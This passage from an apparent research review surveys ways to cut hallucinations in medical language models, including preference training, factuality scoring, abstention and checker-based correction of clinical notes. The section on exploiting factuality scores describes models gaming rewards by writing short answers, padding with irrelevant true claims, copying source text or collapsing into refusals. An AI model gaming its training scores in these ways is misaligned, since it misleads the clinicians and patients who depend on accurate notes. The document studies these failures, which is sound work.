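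The medical knowledge step on its own nearly doubled knowledge hallucinations on the radiology questions and raised hallucinations about the image on the pathology questions from 34.7% to 44.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the instability to the missing image descriptions. The larger model may also have written facts that the smaller one did not know, and the experiments on unknown facts suggest that training on them would be harmful.

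The table makes the size of the improvement look more certain than it is. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the reference steps for both the training examples and the test questions, so the fine-tuned model may have scored better partly by imitating Qwen3.5-Plus's descriptions. The team's automatic filter checked that the steps supported the correct answer, but not that each image description was accurate. However, human evaluators agreed with about 90% to 92% of the automatic judge's hallucination labels.

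### Cleaning the training summaries

Hospitals have large archives of text written by doctors that could serve as training examples, but doctors often include information that is missing from the source the model will receive. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, examined 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. Two senior medical students compared the summaries with the section of the record describing the hospital stay and found 286 hallucinations, most of them unsupported statements.

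Most of these were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who could draw on other parts of the record or on conversations with the patient. But a model trained on the summaries is given only the supplied section, so it learns to invent details. One such model generated an instruction for a patient to increase their metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that did not appear in the source.

The team removed or replaced the unsupported statements in the 100 summaries, then used LoRA to train Llama 2 70B separately on the original and cleaned versions. On 20 new cases, hallucinations fell from 2.60 per summary with the original training summaries to 1.55 with the cleaned ones. The total number of unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7, while the number of missing key facts hardly changed.

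The direction of this result is plausible, but 20 cases are too few to measure the effect precisely. If the two sets of summaries were independent, the difference would be only about 1.5 times its standard error. The team also did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so the study cannot show whether fine-tuning on cleaned examples was better than none. GPT-4, without fine-tuning or worked examples, averaged 0.45 hallucinations on the same 20 cases, although it is a different and stronger model. A later study compared training-free methods with fine-tuning and found that errors doubled after fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries.

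Cleaning the examples is slow. The two students each spent 30 hours labelling the 100 summaries and 6 more settling their disagreements. GPT-4 was too inaccurate to replace them. With its best prompt, only about a fifth of the passages it flagged in the doctors' summaries were hallucinations, and it found only about a fifth of the hallucinations the students had marked.

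## Preference training for factual answers

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model one answer to copy and raises the probability of every token in it. Preference training adds a worse answer to the same prompt, so the model also learns what to avoid. For example, if a doctor never mentioned a dose, the preferred note can leave the dose blank, while the rejected note says "5 mg" but is otherwise identical. Because the invented dose is the only difference, the model learns to avoid it.

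*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limits of training a model to copy text with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that nearly always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but its loss is high if the training text words the answer differently. Its loss can even be higher than that of a model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and cities, including wrong ones. A preference pair can favour the correct answer whatever its wording.

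In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that preference training helped most on harder tasks. On open-ended medical exam questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 7% to 28% with supervised fine-tuning, and to 36% when preference training followed. Preference training added nothing when a simple written rule decided the answer. The study did not count hallucinations.

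### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) calculates a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

In this formula, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π(y) is the probability the model in training gives to the whole answer, and π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy saved before preference training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a change in the probabilities affects the loss.

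At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the note with the blank and cuts that of the note with the invented dose to a quarter. With β = 0.1,

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log 2 − log 0.25]) = −log σ(0.21) ≈ 0.59

With β = 0.3, the same change lowers the loss to 0.43. A larger β therefore lets the model reach a low loss while staying closer to the frozen copy.

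The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. With β = 0.1, the loss would also be 0.59 if the better note's probability halved and the worse note's fell to a sixteenth. The model would then be more likely to write something that is in neither note. Some versions of DPO add the supervised loss on the better answer to keep its probability up.

### Where the pairs come from

The simplest source of preference data is text that clinicians have already written. To train *LDP* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a system that writes colonoscopy reports, the researchers paired expert reports with the model's own drafts and marked the expert reports as better. Physicians' average score for the system rose from 6.7 to 7.2 out of 10, but the detailed scores cover only four cases, and the team did not count hallucinations.

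An expert's report also differs from a draft in phrasing and word order, so a model can lower its loss by imitating the expert's style. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having GPT-4o write a better report that keeps the draft's wording but uses the expert's findings. This does not help if the expert's text contains facts missing from the source, as the patient summaries studied by Hegselmann and colleagues did.

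People can also choose the better of two answers, but the model then learns their habits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that raters tend to score longer answers higher, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness.

Automatic fact scoring is cheaper. Software splits each answer into claims, checks them against a reference, and marks the answer with the larger share of supported claims as better. If the reference is incomplete or out of date, true claims count against an answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked one such scorer, VeriScore, by hand. Where the two human reviewers agreed, VeriScore was correct on about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a model trained on its scores would often learn to avoid true statements.

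Another option is to edit the model's own drafts. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) paired summaries with checker-guided revisions. An edit can isolate one kind of error. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a study that used pairs curated by GPT-4 to train a model to stop inventing comparisons with earlier scans. But if a checker wrongly flags a true statement, the revision removes it and the model learns to omit it. If the checker misses an error, both answers may contain it, and the model then learns nothing about that error from the pair.

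Even in a correctly labelled pair, the better answer may contain errors, and DPO can make those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one.

### Factuality tuning since 2023

Tian and colleagues were early to combine DPO with automatic fact scoring. They had a model write several answers to each question, scored the claims against Wikipedia, and turned the answers into preference pairs. They also tried scoring claims without a reference, by asking a model about each claim 20 times and measuring how far its answers agreed. Like semantic entropy, this method misses errors that the model repeats every time.

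The team tested Llama 2 7B on questions about medical conditions that were not in its training set. With Wikipedia scoring, wrong facts fell from 6.75 per answer after supervised fine-tuning to 3.47 after DPO, and correct facts rose slightly, from 11.75 to 12.53. But when they started from Llama 2's chat version, which had already had preference training, wrong facts fell only from 5.50 to 5.25. The chat version's result is more relevant to hospitals, because the models they can adapt have usually had preference training too.

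Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) later worked on longer answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked examples and then on 3,700 pairs of scored answers. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 37.8% of comparisons. They then used online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and software scores each one. When the score also covered relevance, 68.1% of claims were supported, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers in 54.4% of comparisons.

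Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five such methods, including that one, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained the same base model with each method, only two improved significantly on it. One of them appeared to improve because its answers were extremely short. The other, the online method, improved slightly on biographies after the team removed irrelevant claims. They had given it only a tenth of the published amount of training, so the test does not rule out the larger gains that Chen and colleagues reported. The team also used a small model and trained each version only once.

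### DPO for medical images

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether DPO helps more than extra supervised training. They used LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, two medical models with 7 billion parameters that accept both images and text. The tasks were answering questions about images and writing captions and chest X-ray reports. For each model, the team drew 10,000 examples from the model's original training data and used them both for supervised fine-tuning and to build preference pairs for nine versions of DPO.

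On image questions, LLaVA-Med scored 38.7% before training, 41.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and between 39.0% and 42.0% after DPO. HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 49.1%, 51.9%, and between 49.6% and 53.2% at the same stages. The best DPO versions scored only about one percentage point higher than supervised fine-tuning, and several scored lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from additional training.

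Two experts then examined LLaVA-Med's output for 40 captions and 40 reports, looking for severe misreadings of the image:

| Training | Correct answers to image questions | Severe errors in captions | Severe errors in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| DPO, with errors added to the worse answer | 41.3% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
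| MMedPO, a DPO method that also blurs key image areas | 40.1% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Here DPO did clearly better than supervised fine-tuning, although accuracy on the image questions was almost the same. However, minor errors in captions rose from 7.5% to 30% with the best DPO version. The share of expected findings included in its reports also fell from 15.8% to 11.0%, so the reports may contain fewer errors partly because they include fewer findings.

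As a remedy, Kim and colleagues tested preference pairs built around four common mistakes: naming the wrong type of scan, confusing left and right, misidentifying a body part, and describing a location too vaguely. GPT-4o changed the relevant word in a correct answer, for example from "right" to "left", and kept the other clinical details the same. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose to 45.5%, and a version that instead contrasted images reached 45.6%, 3.6 points above the best existing DPO method. On questions about the type of scan, accuracy rose from 49.8% before training to 69.4%.

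This result supports making pairs from the errors a model commits. But the team did not compare the method with a model fine-tuned only on the correct answers from these new pairs, so the choice of examples may explain part of the gain. The team tested the method only on image questions. GPT-4.1 scored 58.1% on the same questions.

### Hallucinations in infertility advice

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) counted hallucinations in a text-only task. They used 8,201 patient records from a Chinese hospital to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model to diagnose infertility, plan treatment and explain its reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, they continued training with either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method in which the model writes several answers to the same case and training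 reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Two specialists reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written each answer. They found hallucinations in 37 of 200 assessments (18.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and 30 of 200 (15%) after GRPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged 10 of the 67 hallucinations potentially unsafe. The score used in GRPO covered only final decisions, such as the starting dose of a drug, so it did not directly penalize false statements in the model's explanations. The specialists also chose the supervised model's answer as the best about twice as often as GRPO's, although they often disagreed with each other.

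They did not review the DPO model, but its automatic results were poor. The share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis fell from 87% after supervised fine-tuning to 41% after DPO. A second pass through the same pairs cut accuracy on the choice of treatment from 75% to 12%. Training longer on a fixed set of pairs can evidently make a model much less accurate, so a hospital needs to test the model on held-out cases before and after each stage.

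### Training a model to abstain

Preference pairs can also teach abstention. A developer can mark "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer and worse than a correct one. Online training can use points instead. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns an average of

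2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Answering earns more on average than the one point for abstaining only when the probability of a correct answer is above two thirds. If the model rarely reaches that probability, refusing every question earns more than answering every question. KnowRL did collapse into refusals in the runs that used the published code's learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage.

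Overall accuracy hides such changes. Amatya and colleagues put 1,000 SimpleQA questions to each model, and their percentages give the following counts:

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 812 | 154 |
| FLAME (supervised fine-tuning, then DPO) | 32 | 851 | 117 |
| KnowRL | 32 | 822 | 146 |
| FactGRPO (the online method of Chen and colleagues) | 52 | 414 | 534 |
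| FAITH (online training with credit for apt refusals) | 49 | 0 | 951 |

FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones, which could be a net benefit in a clinic. FactGRPO gave more correct answers but more than tripled the number of wrong ones. FAITH never declined to answer, even though its designers meant to reward appropriate refusals. Its supervised stage had trained the model on short answers, and the model apparently kept giving them.

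A test of abstention therefore needs questions the model should answer as well as ones it should decline. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a method that trains models to refuse and explain why, uses both kinds, including medical questions. To measure needless refusals, a hospital can count the questions its model answered correctly before training but now declines. It can also count the questions the model used to get wrong and now declines.

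Ordinary models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four proprietary models in nine languages, and they explicitly refused at most 0.44% of the time. Smaller models also rarely abstain when given the option. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 2.7% of medical questions, although its accuracy was only about 69%. A rise in refusals after training is therefore easy to detect, but evaluators still have to check whether the new refusals replace wrong answers or correct ones.

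### How models exploit factuality scores

Most factuality scores measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that have support. Suppose a complete discharge summary needs 20 facts. A draft with 18 supported claims out of 20 has 90% precision, while a draft with only four claims, all supported, has 100%. Training on precision alone would favour the second draft. Chen and colleagues found that more factual answers tend to be shorter, so DPO can learn to prefer short ones. They avoided this by using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%.

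One correction combines precision with recall, here the number of supported claims divided by the number expected, up to a maximum of 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The longer draft scores 0.90 and the shorter one 0.33. Rewarding detail can lead to padding, however. When Chen and colleagues' model did not know much about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. They tested several combinations of rewards:

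| What the reward measured | Supported claims | Number of supported claims per answer | Judge preferred trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best factuality figures wrote the answers that the judge rated lowest. Adding relevance to the reward mostly solved this, though Amatya and colleagues still found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from their own version of the method. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes another shortcut, copying sentences from the source. A clinical note made of pasted transcript would contain no unsupported statements but would be of little use to a doctor.

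A study can detect these shortcuts by reporting omissions, refusals, answer length and the amount of copied text alongside the hallucination rate. It also needs a measure that was not used in training, ideally a blinded review by clinicians. Tian and colleagues had people check some of their first model's medical answers. The automatic accuracy score had risen from 53% to 81%, while the human score rose from 66% to 84%. The human check confirmed that accuracy had improved, but the automatic score, which was used in training, overstated the gain by about half.

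## Separate checkers in deployed note-writing systems

A checker can supply the pairs for preference training and can also correct each new note before a doctor reads it. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* and Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describe systems that correct notes this way. Both companies sell note-writing software.

### Write, check and correct

The details vary, but the process usually has five steps:

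1. A model drafts the note from the transcript.
2. Software splits the draft into sentences or single claims.
3. The checker compares each claim with the transcript or the patient's record.
4. If the source does not support a claim, the system deletes it or rewrites it to match the source.
5. The checker examines the rewritten claim, and the system keeps it only if it passes.

Tortus gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" and a note that says 500 mg twice daily. Deleting the sentence removes the invented dose but also the note's only mention of paracetamol. Rewriting it keeps the mention but takes longer, and the model may make a new mistake, so the fifth step is necessary.

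Splitting the draft can also introduce errors. One summary that *VeriFact* processed contained an acceptable sentence listing several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The software turned part of it into a claim that an echocardiogram showed no infection around the eyes, which made no sense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart.

This design can fall between the training-free and fine-tuning routes, since a company may train the checker but not the writer. *VeriFact* uses an unmodified Llama 3.1 70B as its checker, whereas Abridge trained its own. Fine-tuning the writer on new facts can damage its existing knowledge, but training a separate checker leaves the writer unchanged. The company can also replace the writer without fine-tuning the new one.

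### What Tortus and Abridge report

Tortus, whose staff took part in the study by Asgari and colleagues, calls its correction system The Shell. The company ran it in the background on more than 150,000 consultations in which its checkers had already flagged at least one unsupported claim. Doctors still received the uncorrected notes. The checkers detected 193,410 hallucinations in total, and The Shell removed 92.7% of them. The share of notes with no detected hallucinations rose from 34% to over 86%.

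That last result appears to cover all notes, including those the checkers did not flag. Tortus says The Shell fully corrected 81% of flagged notes. If the checkers flagged 66% of all notes, the share of clean notes would rise from 34% to about 87% (34% + 0.81 × 66%), which roughly matches the reported figure.

The other figures are harder to reconcile. If 19% of 150,000 notes still contained an unsupported claim, at least 28,500 such claims remained, but 7.3% of 193,410 is only about 14,100. Tortus does not explain the gap, though it may count "unsupported claims" and "hallucinations" differently.

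A larger problem is that the same checkers found the errors and judged the repairs, so the results leave out any error they failed to detect. If the checkers detect a share r of all hallucinations, then

share of all hallucinations removed = 0.927 × r

The Shell would remove 83% of hallucinations if r were 0.9, but only 56% if r were 0.6. Tortus does not report r, but it acknowledges that its checkers do not reliably catch subtler errors, such as contradictions within a note or mistakes about timing. It also says that deleting every flagged statement guarantees a note with no unsupported statements, which would be true only if the checkers missed nothing. Deleting a true statement that the checkers wrongly flagged also counts as a success.

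Tortus also compared its notes with those of three competitors on 50 general practice consultations. It found no hallucinations in 86% of its own notes, 74% of Tandem's, 66% of Heidi's and 36% of Nabla's. The lead over Tandem is six notes, which could easily be due to chance. If Tortus used the same checkers to score the notes, its own product had an advantage, because The Shell had already removed what those checkers flag.

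Abridge trained its checker on more than 50,000 examples, some from general hallucination datasets and some from clinical notes. The checker rates how well the conversation supports each claim and writes out its reasoning. A second system uses that reasoning to correct the claim, delete it, or dismiss the warning as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says they take Prozac, then corrects themselves and says Lexapro, but the draft note lists Prozac. A checker that looked only for a supporting sentence would find the patient's first statement and miss the error, so the checker must also look for later corrections.

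On Abridge's internal test, the checker caught 97% of unsupported claims, while GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, caught 82%. The test covered more than 10,000 realistic encounters and included claims that Abridge had altered to make them unsupported. Altered claims may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, especially if the checker's training examples contained similar alterations.

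Abridge gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because most claims in a note are supported. If a note has 50 claims, one of them unsupported, and the checker wrongly flags 4% of the others, it would flag about two supported claims for every error it caught. The second system can dismiss these warnings, but the company does not say how often it does so correctly.

Neither company cites an outside test of its checker. Their results show that automatic correction is feasible on a large scale, but not how many errors remain in the notes. Counting those errors would require clinicians to review a random sample of notes after the correction step, including notes the checker had passed.

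### How closely checkers agree with clinicians

Researchers have compared other checkers with clinicians' judgments. *VeriFact*, published in NEJM AI in December 2025, checks hospital summaries against a patient's record. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record, then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one summary, it rejected the claim that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock, since the record showed they had intubated the patient for a procedure.

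With the best settings, the checker agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on 92.7% of sentences from model-written summaries and 88.8% of single claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of single claims. *VeriFact* suggests that the system exceeds the average clinician, but it compares the checker's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for single claims.

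It is also easier to agree with a majority than with another individual. Suppose three clinicians label each statement and split two to one on a share s of them. Then

agreement between two clinicians = 1 − 2s/3

agreement of one clinician with the majority = 1 − s/3

Agreement of 88.5% between clinicians would therefore mean about 94% agreement with the majority, and 84.7% would mean about 92%. On this measure, the checker was about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims. The comparison slightly favours the clinicians because their own votes help decide the majority.

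Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker finds errors. Clinicians also found the unsupported statements hard to judge. When at least one of three marked a single claim as not supported, agreement among them was only 34%. A two-to-one split counts as 33%, so the three can rarely have been unanimous.

The amount of evidence affected the checker most. With one retrieval method, agreement on sentences rose from 72.8% with five retrieved facts to 92.7% with 50. The order of the evidence could also matter. One statement attributed a patient's confusion to taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. The checker rejected it when the retrieved facts were sorted by relevance, but accepted it when the same facts were sorted by date.

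*VeriFact* treats everything in the record as true, so it would accept a summary that repeated an old misdiagnosis. It may also reject correct information that a doctor learned at the bedside and added to a draft. The records in the final dataset, described in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), come from a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and lack many types of note. Other hospitals' records may be easier or harder to check.

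A system that checks only the claims in a note cannot find what the note leaves out. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that, of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% omitted relevant information.

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained checkers that also look for omissions. Their method, MedVAL, needs no labels from physicians. A model writes one clean version of a text and another with deliberate errors of severity δ, which ranges from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk). A second model estimates the severity of errors in both versions, giving v₀ for the clean text and v₁ for the altered one. The team kept a pair for training only if the models agreed closely enough, according to the score

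1 − [v₀² + (v₁ − δ)² + (v₁ − v₀ − δ)²]/6

The score is 1 when the estimates match the intended severities exactly. If δ is 0.67 but the second model estimates 0 and 0.33, the score falls to about 0.96. This filter removes examples in which the first model failed to introduce the intended error, provided the second model detects the failure.

Twelve physicians graded 840 test outputs from six tasks, including writing notes from conversations, which was not in the training data. Across ten models, MedVAL training raised the average F1 score for separating safe texts from unsafe ones from 66.2% to 82.8%. For choosing among four levels of risk, the score rose from 36.7% to 51.0%. The trained checkers were fairly good at deciding whether a physician must review a text, but much less reliable at judging how serious its errors were. The test outputs contained deliberate errors, so the scores may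 not apply to the mistakes a note-writing model makes on its own.

### When the same model writes and checks

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) report in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* that their system, CHECK, reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. They tested it on 1,500 answers to questions about clinical trials, not on clinical notes. For each answer, a judge model decided separately whether a database supported it and whether the database contradicted it. An answer counted as a hallucination if the database contradicted it and did not support it.

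| What the answering model received | Factual | Hallucinated | Neither supported nor contradicted | Both supported and contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full trial record as raw data | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Curated summary of the trial | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The improvement came from giving the model better documents, so it is evidence for retrieval. The checker measured hallucinations but did not delete or correct them. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers against those summaries, so an error in a summary could pass into an answer and still count as factual.

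CHECK also includes a trained classifier that needs no database. It compares the probabilities that several models assign to each token of an answer. Their predictions tend to be similar and confident for true statements and to vary more for invented ones. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial answers and 0.96 on descriptions of diseases.

Combining the database check with the classifier can help with errors that a model repeats every time. If the database contradicts an answer but the classifier accepts it, the models may all have learned the same false statement, and CHECK sends the case to a person. When the database neither supports nor contradicts an answer, the classifier gives a provisional verdict. The team reviewed 20 such cases, the ten with the highest hallucination scores and the ten with the lowest, and agreed with the classifier on 19. However,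 these cases should be the easiest to judge.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on OpenManus, a system that questions simulated patients and then makes a diagnosis. Llama 4 ran the system, and a separate call to Llama 4 filtered its output. The researchers looked for answers the system had assumed a patient gave and test results it had invented. The table covers 214 cases adapted from medical exam questions.

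| Version of OpenManus | Hallucinations | Blocked | Not blocked | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 728 | 532 (73%) | 196 | 149 |
| With a physician-assistant prompt | 512 | 399 (78%) | 113 | 93 |
| With that prompt and encouragement to use tools | 461 | 367 (80%) | 94 | 77 |

In the original version, hallucinations got past the filter in 70% of cases. Most of the later improvement came from better prompts, which reduced the number of hallucinations reaching the filter. The paper's headline figure, that safeguards resolved 89.9% of hallucinations, combines the effects of prompts and filtering.

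"Blocked" here means only that the system did not present the hallucination to the patient as an established fact, which could happen even if the filter never recognised it as false. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between affected and unaffected cases, and suggest that hallucinations may have prompted the system to gather more information. In a clinical note, however, an invented test result could mislead the next doctor even if the diagnosis is correct.

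### Doctors as the last check

At Abridge, doctors still review every note before it enters the record. They may know things that are not in the transcript, such as what they saw during an examination or a judgment they never voiced. But they catch some kinds of error better than others.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial at a paediatric emergency department. Staff prepared discharge documents for 59 children in the usual way, and an open-weight model drafted them for another 58. Doctors edited 48 of the model's drafts. They removed 18 of its 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded incorrectly. A wrong expansion can look like ordinary medical language, and a doctor reading quickly may not check the original abbreviation.

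Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. But with only 58 model-drafted cases, the true rate of seriously consequential discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%.

The same kind of error appears in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa. Evaluators found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses, and 14 of these involved misidentified drugs or wrongly expanded acronyms. One response read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". An automatic checker could miss this error if it interprets the abbreviation the same way as the writer. Giving both models the hospital's list of abbreviations might help.

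The number of edits is a poor measure of whether a review worked. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries at NYU Langone, a health system in New York. The pilot covered 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones. This pattern is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to trust polished computer output and overlook its mistakes.

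Results from a ten-week pilot at Stanford were more favourable. TechTarget reports that 11 physicians received AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays and could choose whether to use them. The summaries had a low potential for harm, and the pilot was associated with less burnout.

A larger study at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, suggests how much work a full review would involve. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the study, which evaluated a summary tool built into the Epic record system. The tool wrote 706 summaries but used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. An automated checker split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinations. An average summary had about sixty units, about seven of them flagged, and a doctor would have to search the record to find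 those seven.

The 11.79% figure is uncertain because the researchers validated the checker on only five summaries. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on about nine. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were missed errors. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification, so most seemed aware that the summaries needed checking.

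Some information may be too important to leave to a model, even when a human checks the output. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes generated an average body temperature that was not in the source record. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but they considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The tool now displays vital signs directly from the nursing system and uses the model for narrative material such as radiology reports.

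## Comparisons of both routes on the same task

Most of the studies described so far tested either training-free methods or further training, and each used its own model, cases and definition of an error. A few teams have compared both routes on the same task, with the same reviewers judging every output. These studies are small, but they are easier to interpret than a comparison between one team's retrieval system and another team's fine-tuned model.

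### Discharge instructions

Seethakantha and colleagues tested prompting, self-review, supervised fine-tuning and preference training on the task of turning the record of a hospital stay into plain-language instructions for the patient, which Hegselmann and colleagues had studied earlier. The main comparison used one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For self-review, the model revised its draft summary either alone or with a checker's help. One checker was MedCAT, software that matches clinical terms to medical vocabularies and can flag a drug or procedure that the source never mentions. The other was a language model with written instructions for marking errors. The team then built DPO training pairs without labeling them by hand, using each checker-guided revision as the better answer and the first draft as the worse one.

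The test set covers 20 hospital stays. Two clinicians independently marked the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary, and the team then resolved their disagreements.

| Method | Unsupported additions | Contradictions of the source | Total hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
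| Self-review without a checker | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Self-review guided by MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Self-review guided by the language-model checker | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training on MedCAT-guided revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, probably because the clinicians' summaries contained facts missing from the source. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. Clinicians still rated the fine-tuned model's summaries as more fluent and coherent, so judging the models by readability alone would have favored the one with more hallucinations. Their score for consistency with the source fell from 4.08 to 3.03, and their score for relevance fell slightly, from 3.23 to 3.03.

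Preference training gave the lowest total, but the whole improvement came from a two-thirds drop in unsupported additions. All eight contradictions remained. The annotation guidelines' example of a contradiction is a summary that gives a pacemaker's rate as 50 when the recorded rate is 40. Such an error may be more dangerous than an addition because it gives the patient a wrong value for something that matters to their care.

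Self-review had almost the opposite effect. Without a checker, it cut contradictions from 8 to 2 but raised additions from 21 to 29. The revision prompt included an instruction to add important information missing from the draft, which may have encouraged the model to add too much.

Surprisingly, preference training did not reduce contradictions, even though the MedCAT-guided revisions used for training seem to have corrected most of them. This may be because a model can learn a general habit of leaving out doubtful details, whereas avoiding a contradiction requires reading each record correctly. If so, a hospital might do best to train the model on preferences and then have it review its drafts against the record. The team did not test that combination.

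With only 20 stays, some of these differences could be due to chance. The fall from 29 to 15 would be borderline statistically significant if every hallucination were independent, but hallucinations tend to cluster in particular summaries, which weakens the evidence. The difference between the better checker-guided review (22) and preference training (15) could easily be due to chance. The rise to 57 is much less likely to be. The paper's headline result for preference training also comes from the better of the two checkers, so it may slightly overstate the benefit.

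Supervised fine-tuning used the clinicians' original summaries, while preference training used revisions that a checker had helped to clean. The team did not try supervised fine-tuning on those revisions alone, so the cleaner examples may account for part of preference training's advantage. Hegselmann and colleagues had already found that cleaning the training summaries reduced hallucinations.

The choice of base model mattered as much as the choice of method. Gemma-3-4B, a smaller open model, made 15 errors with prompting alone, the same number as Llama-3.1-8B after preference training. Training reduced Gemma's errors only to 13, while it reduced Llama-3.2-3B's from 26 to 13. A single clinician marked the smaller models' summaries, so these counts are less reliable, but they suggest that a hospital should try several base models before training one.

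GPT-5 made 36 errors with prompting, more than the much smaller Llama, although the clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries higher for relevance. GPT-5 may have made more errors because it included more information, but the paper does not report the length of the summaries or the number of missing facts. Differences in reviewing probably matter too, since Hegselmann and colleagues' reviewers found only nine hallucinations in the summaries that the older GPT-4 wrote for the same test set.

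### Questions after surgery

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with retrieval directly. The Mayo Clinic team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer patients' questions about topics such as pain, wound drains and diet after surgery.

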